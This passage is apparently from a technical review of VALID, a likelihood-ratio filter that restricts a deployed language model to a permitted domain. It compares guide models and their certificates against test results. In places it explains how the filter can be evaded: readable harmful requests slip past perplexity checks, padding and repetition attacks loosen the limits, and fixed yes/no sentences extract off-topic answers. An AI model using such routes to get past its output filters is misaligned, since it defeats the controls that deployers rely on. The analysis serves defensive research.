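The models contained information about the domain that perplexity did not reveal. Ren, Luo and colleagues also compared the model's internal representation of each output with the average representations for the model's training domain and for general text. A score based on this comparison reached an AUC of 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.951 on IT text. It failed on law, with an AUC of 0.355, perhaps because the legal texts share so many words with the training data.

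These results apply only partly to VALID. Ren, Luo and colleagues scored each output given its input, so their perplexity corresponds to L(y|x) rather than G(y). They show that a model's confidence in its own answer is a poor sign that the answer is in-domain. Arora, Huang and He scored text without a prompt, as G does, but their GPT-2 is a pretrained guide with further training on permitted text, an advantage that an untuned guide lacks.

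### Harmful text

Harmful text needs separate treatment because a perplexity filter, which refuses text with a low per-token likelihood, can stop some attacks and give a false impression of safety. The string of odd characters that defeated the health chatbot in Emde and colleagues' example is unlike anything in ordinary documents. A pretrained model will therefore assign it a very low likelihood, and a perplexity filter on prompts has a good chance of catching it.

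The chatbot's five-point plan for tax fraud, however, consists of common words in grammatical sentences, arranged in a familiar format. If an attacker asks for it in plain English, with an invented reason for needing it, the prompt contains nothing unusual for the filter to catch either. Low likelihood is a sign of gibberish, but harmful advice has to be readable to be useful, so a filter that looks for low likelihood tends to miss it.

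Pretrained models have also seen text of this kind. Web corpora include forum posts about fraud, court reports, crime fiction and chemistry textbooks. Developers often filter their corpora, but by the mixture bound, filtering has little effect on likelihood unless it removes nearly everything. Cutting a harmful domain from 0.1% of the corpus to one part in a million raises the maximum log-likelihood penalty for rarity from 10 bits to 20 for a whole response, or from 0.05 to 0.1 bits per token over 200 tokens. The model might also fit the remaining examples less well, which would lower the likelihood further. If the filter removes the domain completely, the bound no longer applies, and the likelihood depends on what the model can infer from related text. For tax fraud, that includes plenty of lawful tax advice.

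None of the experiments described above used harmful answers as the out-of-domain set, so the claim that such answers would pass a likelihood filter is an inference from the training objective. The edited film reviews provide some indirect support. Annotators changed each review as little as possible to reverse its sentiment, and likelihood separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. Harmful instructions can be just as close to harmless ones. Changing a few words can turn advice on which household cleaners to keep apart into instructions for making toxic gas, and the rest of the text would be equally likely in both versions.

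## What goes wrong when the guide is a pretrained model

A pretrained guide weakens a VALID filter in two ways. The log ratio no longer separates permitted answers from forbidden ones, because L and G assign similar likelihoods to both. The certified limit also loosens, because it is proportional to G(y) and a pretrained G gives forbidden text a high likelihood.

### The ratio stops separating domains

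In the worked example above, L assigned a probability of 0.10 per token to both 100-token answers, while a specialist guide assigned 0.05 to the medical answer and 0.01 to the forbidden one. A pretrained guide might instead assign 0.08 per token to both. It would be a better language model than the specialist, since it predicts even the medical answer better, but the log ratio would then be log2(0.10/0.08), or 0.32 bits per token, for both answers.

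No threshold can separate two equal scores. The filter releases both answers if k is above 0.32 and refuses both if it is below. With the specialist, any k from 1 up to 3.32 would have released the medical answer and refused the other.

| | Specialist, in-domain answer | Specialist, out-of-domain answer | Pretrained guide, either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token likelihood under G | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
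| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Decision at k = 2 | release | refuse | release |
| Certified limit at k = 2 | about 10^-70 | about 10^-140 | about 10^-49 |
| Constriction ratio (exponent) | −30 | 40 | −51 |

### The certified limit loosens

At k = 2, the limit with the pretrained guide is 2^200 × 0.08^100 = 0.32^100, or about 10^-49. This is far higher than 10^-100, the probability L itself gives the forbidden answer under an ordinary prompt.

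Lowering k tightens the limit, but not by enough. With k just above 0.32, the limit is about 10^-100, the same as L's own probability, so it adds nothing. If the deployer sets k below 0.32 to get a lower limit, the filter refuses the medical answer too. With a single try, whatever the guide, the limit is below L's probability for a given prompt only if the filter refuses the answer to that prompt.

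A limit of 10^-49 applies to each wording of an answer separately, so L can still answer an off-topic question nearly every time, even if each wording has a probability of only about 10^-100.

The limit does help against one kind of attack. Emde and colleagues call a certificate useful if it is small compared with the highest probability L gives the text under any prompt. In the earlier example, where an attacker tells L to repeat the forbidden text, L's likelihood rose to 0.9 per token, or about 3 × 10^-5 for the whole text. With the pretrained guide, the ratio is then 3.49 bits per token, so the filter still rejects the answer at k = 2, and the limit of 10^-49 holds for every other prompt. A pretrained guide can therefore stop L from reciting a fixed text, but not from answering an off-topic question in its own words, which is what most off-topic users want.

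Short answers make the problem worse. For a ten-token forbidden answer and a target of 10^-9, k could be as high as 3.65 with the specialist as guide, but only 0.65 with the pretrained model. At k = 0.65, the filter meets the target but releases both answers in the example. For a five-token answer, k would have to be −2.34. The filter would then release an answer only if its per-token likelihood under L was less than a fifth of that under G, so it would block nearly everything L writes.

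A guide can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose a guide gives 0.09 per token to the medical answer and 0.08 to the forbidden one. A threshold of 0.2 separates them, but the limit for the forbidden answer is only about 10^4 times lower than L's own probability, compared with 10^40 times lower for the specialist at k = 2. A very poor guide that gives 0.01 per token to both answers has the opposite problem. At k = 2 its limit for the forbidden answer is a strong 10^-140, but it also refuses the medical answer.

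### What the ratio measures instead

Real models never agree exactly, so a filter with a pretrained guide will still rank some answers above others. Much of the remaining difference comes from the prompt, which only L reads. Suppose G behaves exactly like L without a prompt, so that G(y) = L(y). The log ratio is then

log2 L(y|x) − log2 L(y).

This is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the answer, which measures, in bits, how much more probable the prompt makes the answer. It is zero if the prompt doesn't change the answer's probability, and high if the answer is improbable on its own but probable given the prompt.

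This formula doesn't include the topic, so the filter refuses answers that depend strongly on the prompt, whatever they are about. Suppose a health bot advises a user to rest, drink water and see a doctor if the symptoms continue. That advice fits hundreds of questions, so L might give it a probability of 0.30 per token with the prompt and 0.25 without, a score of 0.26 bits. An answer that names the user's two medicines and explains how they interact might get 0.50 with the prompt and 0.05 without, a score of 3.32 bits. At k = 2, the filter releases the general advice and refuses the specific answer. It would also release general remarks about football and refuse specific ones.

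Answer length matters too, because a long answer to a short question will pass on almost any subject. By Bayes' rule, the pointwise mutual information also equals log2 L(x|y) − log2 L(x), the number of bits by which the answer makes the prompt more probable. L(x|y) can't exceed 1, so the total score can't exceed −log2 L(x), the surprisal of the prompt, while the threshold k·N grows with the answer. For example, a 20-token question with 3 bits per token has a surprisal of 60 bits, so a 30-token answer can score up to 2 bits per token, but a 400-token answer can't score more than 0.15. This bound is exact only if L(y) is the average of L(y|x) over all prompts, which a model with an empty prompt only approximates.

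The role of the topic becomes clearer in the averages. Take the prompts on one subject, and let A be the distribution of L's answers to all of them together. The average log ratio for that subject is

I(X;Y) + KL(A‖G).

I(X;Y) is the mutual information between prompts and answers, the average of the pointwise values within the subject. A filter with a specialist guide relies on the KL term to recognise the topic. When the guide is pretrained, this term is small for nearly every subject, so differences in mutual information can determine the ranking.

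Other researchers use nearly the same comparison for purposes unrelated to topic. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) trains one model with the input and one without it, then takes the difference in the log-probabilities they give to the correct answer. A high value means the example is easy for that kind of model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a related measure, instruction-following difficulty, which compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction. Low difficulty means the instruction helps the model a lot in predicting the response. With a pretrained guide, VALID would tend to refuse the answers that these measures rate as easiest.

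### A test with an untuned guide

Zhang and colleagues tested a pretrained guide as a baseline for their own method. Their L was Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The guide was Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same family, with no further training.

One reason to expect this guide to resemble L is that it was trained partly to imitate models closely related to L. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page for the guide, *Llama 3.2 1B*, its developers used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets during pretraining.

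The permitted answers came from PubMedQA, a set of questions and answers on biomedical research. The out-of-domain answers came from three sources:

- SQuAD, in which each answer is a span of text copied from a Wikipedia passage (about 5,800 examples).
- ShareGPT, which contains real users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies (about 6,800).
- Magpie, a synthetic set of instructions and replies generated by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (about 6,800).

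Zhang and colleagues removed medical topics from SQuAD and Magpie, and dropped SQuAD answers shorter than ten tokens. They trained other guides on these examples and tested on held-out examples from the same sources. The filter scored the datasets' reference answers in one test and L's own answers to the same prompts in another, which is closer to how a deployed filter works. L had one try per prompt, and they chose k on a separate validation set of 1,000 permitted and 1,000 out-of-domain examples.

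They also tested the guide on text from other sources. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations between users and 25 different language models, and WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from each after filtering out medical ones. They added 900 mathematics questions and another 100 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written as medical stories, such as dosage calculations.

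| Out-of-domain test set | AUC of the untuned guide |
|---|---|
| Reference answers (SQuAD, ShareGPT, Magpie) | 0.286 |
| Answers generated by L to the same prompts | 0.264 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.187 |
| WildChat | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.063 |
| Mathematics in a medical story | 0.060 |

All six results are well below 0.5, so the rankings are inverted. On the mathematics questions, a random medical answer had a higher rejection score than a random mathematical one about 94% of the time.

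A deployer could reverse the rule and refuse answers with a low ratio. This would raise the AUC on mathematics to about 0.94, but the certificate would no longer hold, because its proof requires every released answer to have a ratio below the threshold.

The refusal rates were poor as well. At the chosen threshold, the filter refused 19.6% of the out-of-domain reference answers and 3.1% of the permitted ones. Among generated answers, it refused 8.7% of the out-of-domain ones and 7.4% of the permitted ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups. On mathematics, the selection rule picked k = 0, and the filter refused every answer, including the medical ones.

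The certificates loosened, as expected from the example. The median constriction ratio was −365 for reference answers and −275 for generated ones, on a logarithmic scale whose base Zhang and colleagues don't state. A typical out-of-domain answer therefore had a certified limit hundreds of logarithmic units above the probability L assigned it. On mathematics the median was positive, at 47, but only because the filter refused everything.

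### Why the ranking is inverted

The guide gives both kinds of text high likelihoods, which explains why it fails to separate them but not why it ranks them in the wrong order. The explanations below are inferences from the published results, and no experiment has tested them directly on this guide.

Mutual information predicts an inversion if the permitted answers are short and specific and the others are long. The medical answers are fairly short. Emde and colleagues found that 67% of the PubMedQA answers in their test had between 15 and 38 tokens. Chatbot replies are often several paragraphs long, which spreads the prompt's information over many more tokens and lowers the score per token.

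The results for the reference answers fit this account. The filter refused a fifth of the out-of-domain answers at a threshold that only 3.1% of the medical answers exceeded, so those answers ranked above nearly all the medical ones. Since the overall AUC is only 0.286, the other four-fifths must have ranked above a random medical answer only about 12% of the time. The out-of-domain set seems to contain a minority of answers with very high scores and a majority with very low ones. SQuAD answers make up about 30% of the set and are typically shorter than the medical ones, so they could account for much of the high-scoring minority. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat contain only chatbot replies, and the AUC is lower on both. Scores by source would show whether the SQuAD explanation is right, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

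Entropy could also contribute. It cancels when two models score the same text on equal terms, but it still limits the score here. L(y|x) can't exceed 1, so the score per token can't exceed G's surprisal per token. If G gives a text a probability of 0.7 per token, no prompt can raise its score above 0.51 bits per token. Worked arithmetic repeats the same numbers and symbols, and chatbot replies use many stock phrases, so both may be easy to predict without the prompt. Biomedical findings contain rarer terms, so they can score higher.

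In the test on generated answers, L wrote both the medical and the out-of-domain answers, and the AUC was still only 0.264. So the failure can't be due entirely to the guide predicting text written by language models better than text written by people, which is one version of the entropy explanation.

The difference in size between the models may also matter. An 8-billion-parameter model probably has a larger advantage over a 1-billion-parameter one on technical medical text than on everyday chat. This would raise the ratio for medical answers even if the prompt had no effect.

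These causes overlap, and the published figures can't separate them. It would be useful to match permitted and out-of-domain answers for length and for surprisal under G, then measure the AUC again. Emde and colleagues matched answers for length when they studied the certificates of their specialist guide, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for their untuned guide. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one untuned guide, from the same family as L, so the inversion may differ in size for other pairs of models.

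### False medical answers

The untuned guide did much better on a test of false medical answers. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write convincing explanations for the false versions. The filter should refuse these answers even though they are medical in subject and style. The untuned guide reached an AUC of 0.841, higher than either from-scratch guide.

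Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training a guide from scratch on limited data makes it worse at modeling meaning and facts. A model pretrained on broad text has been trained on far more medical text than a small specialist model, so it may give false claims a lower likelihood.

But that alone wouldn't raise the rejection score, because the ratio rises for a false answer only if G's likelihood falls by more than L's. L is the larger model and is also conditioned on the question, so its likelihood should fall at least as much as G's.

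Another possible explanation is that a close relative of L wrote the false answers, so L may assign their wording a very high probability given the question. The score could then be high because of who wrote the answer, whether or not it is true. Having the same model write both the true and the false answers would remove this difference in authorship.

But the from-scratch guides scored the same answers and had the same clues to authorship available. The untuned guide still did better, so it seems to have learned something in pretraining that they lacked. This is a reason to keep what a guide learned in pretraining and try to correct its ranking, though the evidence comes from a single test set.

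## The case for a guide that has seen only permitted text

A model trained only on permitted text has not learned to give forbidden text a high likelihood. Emde and colleagues built VALID on this idea, and in their tests even small guides trained this way gave strong certificates for most out-of-domain answers.

### The argument from ignorance

Training shifts probability from all other texts to those in the corpus. If the corpus contains only medical answers, a tax-fraud plan gains likelihood only through the words and grammar it shares with them. The guide gives each token of the plan a slightly lower probability than a token of a medical answer, and these differences multiply over the length of the text. With the likelihoods from the worked example, a permitted answer of ten tokens is about 10 million times as probable as a forbidden one, and at 100 tokens the factor is about 10^70. Emde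 and colleagues observed the same pattern in their medical guide, where the gap in log-likelihood between medical and other answers widened with length.

A guide trained only on permitted text needs no examples of forbidden text. This is an advantage because whoever collects such examples may overlook the subject an attacker chooses. Emde and colleagues give the example of bomb-making. Their guide was trained on no text about it, so it is extremely unlikely to produce correct and coherent instructions, and for the same reason it gives such instructions a low likelihood.

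The guide can also be weak at the chatbot's own task. Emde and colleagues measured the difference in skill on an artificial task in which a model reads a string of characters and must sort or otherwise transform it. A small model trained only on the permitted task, sorting integers, produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time. A larger model trained on all the tasks did so 91% to 93% of the time. This gap is the reason for keeping L instead of letting a small specialist answer users directly.

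An attacker could try telling L to start its answer with a string to which the guide G happens to assign high probability, and then give the forbidden content. Emde and colleagues expect this to be hard, since the guide is usually a private model and the attacker learns only whether the system released an answer. The theorem still covers the combined text, but the padding can loosen the limit, as in the repetition attack described above.

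### Three tests

Emde and colleagues trained a guide for each of three domains, using the GPT-2 architecture and random starting weights.

| Permitted domain | General model | Guide | Out-of-domain test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 33.7M parameters | Film reviews, other short English texts and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 109.3M parameters | Other newsgroup topics, plus the texts above |
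| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184M parameters | Non-medical SQuAD answers |

The Shakespeare guide has 33.7 million parameters, but fewer than a million of them are in the network that does the predicting. The guide uses Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and stores 128 numbers for each, which takes up nearly 33 million parameters.

Emde and colleagues first trained the medical guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA. They then trained it on answers that L had written to 100,000 PubMedQA questions, because the guide has to score L's writing. The two stages together took about two hours on eight H100 processors.

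With k set so that each filter refused 10% of permitted answers, 95% of the out-of-domain samples in all three domains had a certified limit below 10^-10. In the medical test, the median constriction ratio was about 10^24, and 99% of the SQuAD answers had a ratio of at least 10^6. The medians for news and Shakespeare were higher.

The medical figures understate how well the guide separates SQuAD answers from PubMedQA answers, because the SQuAD answers tend to be shorter. When Emde and colleagues resampled the two sets to match their lengths, the certificates separated them much better. However, SQuAD answers come from Wikipedia, and a guide trained on biomedical abstracts and chatbot answers may recognise them by style as well as by subject.

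Emde and colleagues also report, for news and Shakespeare, that the constriction was strongest for the out-of-domain samples L was most likely to write. A deployer most needs constriction on these samples, but the result partly follows from how the constriction ratio is defined. L's likelihood is in the numerator, so the ratio rises with that likelihood if G's score stays the same.

A domain certificate is harder to get than a good median because it depends on the worst answer in the test sample. For medicine, Emde and colleagues could certify ε = 10^-5 while refusing 15% of permitted answers. Their example of a busy service uses a much stricter limit of 10^-9. If every request to that service were the best possible attack, a limit of 10^-5 would still allow one forbidden response to be released about 3,000 times a year.

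In the news test, the sequences with the highest likelihood under both models included meaningless repetitions, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" several times over. Emde and colleagues judged that these did not represent misuse, and for this test they reported the 99.99th percentile of likelihood instead of the true maximum. The repetitions show that training only on permitted text doesn't remove the effect of predictability.

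Emde and colleagues adapted the PubMedQA benchmark to measure how much certification reduces usefulness. A question counts as correct only if L chooses the right answer from yes, no and maybe, and the filter accepts the dataset's full written answer.

| Certificate | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| ε = 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| ε = 10^-10 | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues write on their project page that the system certified at 10^-10 can still answer medical questions correctly. It does answer many, but the filter rejected about a third of the questions L had got right. Zhang and colleagues later measured much lower certified scores for the released guide. The benchmark also tests the filter on the dataset's written answers, so it doesn't directly measure how often users would receive a correct answer from L.

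### Detection and certification need different thresholds

The threshold that best separates permitted from forbidden answers is usually too high to give the tightest certificates. In the medical test on reference answers, detection was best at a threshold of k = 5.35, where the filter refused 99% of out-of-domain answers and 1% of medical ones, and the median constriction was 10^19. Lowering k until the filter refused 10% of medical answers raised the median constriction to about 10^24.

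Lowering the threshold k barely improves detection, because the filter already refuses nearly every out-of-domain answer, but it continues to improve the certificates. For a 20-token answer, reducing k by 1 divides the limit by 2^20, or about a million, whether or not the filter's decision changes. With k = 5.35 and one try, a forbidden answer has a limit below 1 only if G gives it a probability of less than about 0.025 per token.

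Emde and colleagues repeated the medical test with guides of three sizes, on answers that L had generated. The table gives the median exponent of the constriction ratio for out-of-domain answers.

| False rejection rate | 27M guide | 60M guide | 184M guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| 5% | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 | 33 |
| 20% | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| 50% | 81 | 96 | 89 |

A deployer who will accept only 1% false rejections gets a median limit above L's own probability, which adds little protection. At 10% the median limit is very strong, but the limit is weak for some answers. With the 184M guide, a tenth of the out-of-domain answers had an exponent of −8 or lower.

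The smallest guide did worst throughout. The 60M guide gave slightly better ratios than the 184M guide, but the 184M guide gave better domain certificates. Emde and colleagues suspect that the 184M guide had begun to overfit, learning peculiarities of its limited training data. The gain from adding parameters was small.

Letting L try again recovers some of the refused answers. With five tries, the false rejection rate in the medical test fell by roughly half for thresholds above 2, while the certified limits loosened by a factor of only five. The extra tries take more computing time.

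### What an ignorant guide misses

Emde and colleagues accept that a small guide captures meaning poorly. It often can't distinguish two similar sentences that make opposite claims, so a wrong medical answer in the right style may pass. They describe VALID as a way to stop a model from answering on other subjects, and don't expect it to make the model's medical advice true or safe. Zhang and colleagues make this weakness a central objection. They argue that deployers often have little text about their own domain, and that a guide trained on so little may rely on style and terminology. Their later tests found that from-scratch guides performed poorly on false medical answers and on mathematics disguised as medicine.

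The guide can also assign low likelihood to permitted text that is unlike its training data. Emde and colleagues tried the medical filter on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and clinical knowledge. With a certificate of ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, the system scored only 37.1%. At ε = 10^-10 it scored 14.1%. The guide's likelihoods for these answers lay between those for PubMedQA and those for SQuAD, and many were low enough for the filter to refuse the answers. Emde and colleagues believe that training the guide on similar exam answers would help, but they did not test this. A deployer would then have to collect examples of every kind of permitted answer, which offsets some of the work saved by not collecting forbidden ones.

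VALID also doesn't give the guide the prompt, so some answers are ambiguous however good the guide is. Emde and colleagues imagine a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a good reply to a user who asks how often a tax report is due, but bad advice for one who asks how often to shower. G assigns the answer the same likelihood in both cases. L's likelihood may differ between the two prompts, so the filter's decisions may differ too, but the test doesn't check whether the answer suits the question.

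The certificate has the same gap, because it limits the probability of particular texts. "Once a year" is in a tax bot's permitted domain, so a deployer would not put it in the forbidden set. A user could get yes-or-no answers on any subject by asking the bot to reply with one permitted sentence for yes and another for no.

One remedy is to fine-tune L to write self-contained answers that repeat the key words of the question. If the reply is "You should shower once a year", the guide can use the word "shower" to identify the topic. The remedy works only if L follows its training even under attack. A better guide alone would not solve the problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which starts from a pretrained guide, inherits the problem from VALID.

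### More permitted text

If limited training data makes the guide weak, more data should help. Zhang and colleagues trained guides on 5,000 to 20,000 PubMedQA pairs and compared them with the guide that Emde and colleagues released, which used about 200,000. The out-of-domain test answers came from SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie.

| Training pairs | AUC, reference answers | AUC, L's answers | Chosen k, L's answers | Median constriction, L's answers |
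|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.948 | 7.8 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.959 | 7.1 | 251 |
| 15,000 | 0.996 | 0.966 | 6.6 | 264 |
| 20,000 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 6.2 | 270 |
| 200,000 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 3.7 | 264 |

Performance on L's answers improved up to 15,000 or 20,000 pairs and then levelled off. It hardly changed on reference answers, and the guide with the most data had the lowest AUC. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model trained from scratch needs far more data than this before it improves consistently.

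The chosen thresholds suggest another possible explanation. As the number of pairs rose from 20,000 to 200,000, k fell from 6.2 to 3.7, probably because the guide had become better at predicting medical answers. The lower k should have tightened the certificates, but the median constriction did not improve, so the guide's likelihood for typical out-of-domain answers must have risen by about as much. Training on more medical text probably makes the guide better at predicting ordinary English on any subject. If so, adding permitted data improves its predictions of both medical and out-of-domain text, and much larger datasets might not help either.

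The comparison can't settle which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues trained the four smaller-data guides but took the fifth from Emde and colleagues, so the training may differ in other ways. An AUC of 0.995 on reference answers also leaves little room for improvement.

The same table supports Emde and colleagues on one point. A guide trained from scratch on only 5,000 permitted pairs reached an AUC of 0.948 on L's answers, compared with 0.264 for the untuned Llama guide. A from-scratch guide needs very little data to detect out-of-domain text this different from medicine.

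### Pretraining on a filtered corpus

Emde and colleagues propose larger specialised guides as a next step. They did not test any, because language models trained from scratch on a single domain are rare and few deployers could expect to have one.

A developer could get around the shortage of text by pretraining a larger guide on a broad corpus after removing the forbidden domains. The guide would learn general English and many facts without training on the text it should score as unlikely. This suits a deployer who wants to forbid a short list of harmful subjects. It helps much less with a health bot that should refuse everything except health questions, because the developer would have to remove football, cookery and every other subject, which would leave the same training set as the from-scratch guide's.

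Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how little a model knows about a topic after text on that topic is filtered out of its training data. None of them used the filtered model as a guide, so their results are only indirect evidence about VALID.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens after removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed subjects and showed no loss of general ability. They still resisted relearning after 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material.

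These models could use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. VALID's guide doesn't receive the prompt, but it does receive the earlier part of the answer it is scoring. If a long forbidden answer explains its own terms, its later sentences would probably be easier for the guide to predict. O'Brien and colleagues also measured knowledge mainly through exam questions, and a model can fail a question about a virus but still assign a fairly high probability to a paragraph about it.

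Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured something closer to what a guide does. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then recorded the models' loss on medical articles, which is their average surprisal per token. For the largest model, removing whole documents raised this loss as much as cutting an unfiltered model's training compute about 30-fold. Removing individual medical tokens, including those in otherwise unrelated documents, raised it as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Both effects grew with model size.

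Token filtering works better than document filtering because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents either leaves such fragments in or removes a lot of harmless text with them.

Loss changes slowly with compute, so even a 7,000-fold cut does not leave a model almost totally ignorant. Suppose an unfiltered model needs 3 bits per token for medical text, and every tenfold cut in compute raises this by a ninth. A 30-fold cut brings the loss to about 3.5 bits, and a 7,000-fold cut to about 4.5. The larger increase, 1.5 bits per token, would be useful to a filter, though smaller than the gap of 2.32 bits in the worked example. Rathi and Radford also stripped unrelated tokens from their test articles. A guide has to score every token in an answer, including common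 words that are still easy to predict after filtering, so the average gap would be smaller.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) concludes that filtering delays a capability but does not prevent it, because the rest of the corpus teaches part of what the filter removed. Some of its clearest evidence comes from chess models trained only on games in which neither player gives check, a direct attack on the king that the opponent must answer. At the first check in new games, these models ranked the reply actually played above all other legal moves in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

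The model's likelihoods suffered more than its ranking of the legal replies, which is only part of the skill. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left the checks in the games but removed the replies from the training loss. The resulting model put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Removing whole games that contained a check had 78% to 87% of the effect of removing the same share of replies from the loss.

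A 7-billion-parameter language model showed a similar partial deficit after documents about the programming language Rust were filtered to 3% of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. A guide with that much skill would hardly rate Rust code as improbable, although the model may have learned some of what it knew from the Rust documents that remained.

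Other skills disappeared almost completely. Marosi and Antal trained a model on text descriptions of molecules but excluded from the loss the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. The model gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004, which adds about 11 bits of surprisal each time one appears. Filtering therefore seems to work best on material that nothing else in the corpus resembles.

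A filtered model can also relearn a missing subject quickly. When Marosi and Antal resumed training on unfiltered text, the Rust model closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Because Rust is rare in their corpus, only about 20,000 of those tokens were Rust. In their chess and web-text experiments, further general training widened the deficit left by filtering, but the model then needed less training to acquire the missing skill. An attacker can't retrain a private guide, so the danger comes from the deployer's own updates. Emde and colleagues trained their medical guide in its final stage on answers written by L. A developer who did the same with a filtered guide would have to check those answers carefully for forbidden material.

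Filtering out a subject has limited effect because a model can still learn about it from related text. In the chess models, removing training on similar king-safety positions cut the estimated contribution from the rest of the corpus by 63%, compared with 19% to 33% for removing random positions. A developer who wants a guide to be ignorant of a subject may therefore have to remove related text as well. For harmful medical advice, that related text is the permitted domain, which a health guide has to learn.

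## The case for retraining a pretrained guide with contrastive objectives

A deployer can also start from a pretrained model and train it to give forbidden text a low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues call this approach PRISM, short for "PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification". PRISM keeps the VALID procedure and changes only the guide.

### The argument for negative examples

One argument for contrastive retraining is that in-domain text is harder to get than out-of-domain text. A customer-support system or a specialised company tool has limited text about its own subject, and collecting good medical answers often takes an expert. Text on other subjects is plentiful, so the deployer of a medical system can take a general chat dataset, remove the medical conversations and use the rest as negative examples.

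A pretrained model has also already learned English and many facts, which a guide trained from scratch has to learn from the small amount of permitted text. On this view, the pretrained model only has to learn which subjects to score low.

Zhang and colleagues see little need for garbled text among the negative examples, because the guide scores only L's output, which consists of coherent sentences. That is reasonable for ordinary users. But an attacker can prompt L to produce strange output, such as the long repetitions that loosen VALID's limits, and the negative examples don't specifically train the guide to score those low.

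The argument has two other gaps. PRISM depends on the guide generalising from the subjects in its negative examples to whichever subject an attacker chooses. The argument also overstates the problem of scarce permitted text, since a guide trained from scratch did well with 5,000 permitted pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained every PRISM guide on 20,000 permitted examples, so they did not test whether PRISM works better when permitted text is really scarce.

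### How PRISM trains the guide

The guide starts as Llama-3.2-1B, the same model that did badly without further training. The permitted training set is a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 PubMedQA pairs. The out-of-domain set has about the same number of answers, drawn from SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie.

Zhang and colleagues used the VALID model to remove medical entries from Magpie and prepared the test data the same way. This probably makes the test a little easier for from-scratch guides, because the filter would tend to remove the non-medical answers that these guides mistake for medical ones.

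The training method is QLoRA (quantised low-rank adaptation), which stores the frozen pretrained weights at low precision and adds a pair of thin matrices to some of the large weight matrices. Training changes only these thin matrices, which contain about 5.6 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the guide's total. Each update uses 32 examples, and every guide finished training within 24 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

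The PRISM variants differ in their training loss. Zhang and colleagues tried four losses, training for one pass through the data with gradient ascent, two with binary classification, and five with each of the two preference methods.

### Gradient ascent

Write E_T for an average over the permitted training answers and E_F for an average over the out-of-domain ones. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss

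L_CE = −E_T[log G(y)],

which raises the likelihood of permitted answers. PRISM-GA adds a second term:

L_GA = L_CE + E_F[log G(y)].

Minimising the second term lowers the likelihood of out-of-domain answers. The name comes from climbing the usual loss on those answers instead of descending it.

The gradient of the second term is E_F[∇ log G(y)], which gives every out-of-domain answer a weight of 1, however unlikely the answer has already become. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is 1 − p. An out-of-domain token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets a push of 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999, so the out-of-domain term can't settle down. The permitted term can, because the same factor pushes permitted tokens in the opposite direction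 and fades as p approaches 1.

The loss also has no lower bound, because log G(y) can decrease without limit. Suppose an update makes permitted answers 150 nats less likely and out-of-domain answers 200 nats less likely. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit, equal to 1.44 bits.) The loss improves by 50 nats, even though the guide has become much worse at recognising permitted text.

### Negative Preference Optimization

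Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, adds a floor. It compares the guide with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the guide from before the retraining. Let r = G(y)/G_ref(y), so r starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + r^β)] + L_CE,

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As G(y) approaches zero, so does r^β, and the first term approaches zero and can go no lower.

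The gradient of that term is the gradient-ascent one with each answer multiplied by the weight

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

The weight is 1 at the start of training and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. If an answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 100 nats and β is 0.1, then r^β is e^-10 and the weight is about 0.00009, so training has almost stopped acting on that answer.

| Fall in log-likelihood | Gradient ascent | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
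|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 99.5% | 95% | 54% | 1.3% |
| 100 nats | 100% | 95% | 54% | 0.009% | practically 0 |
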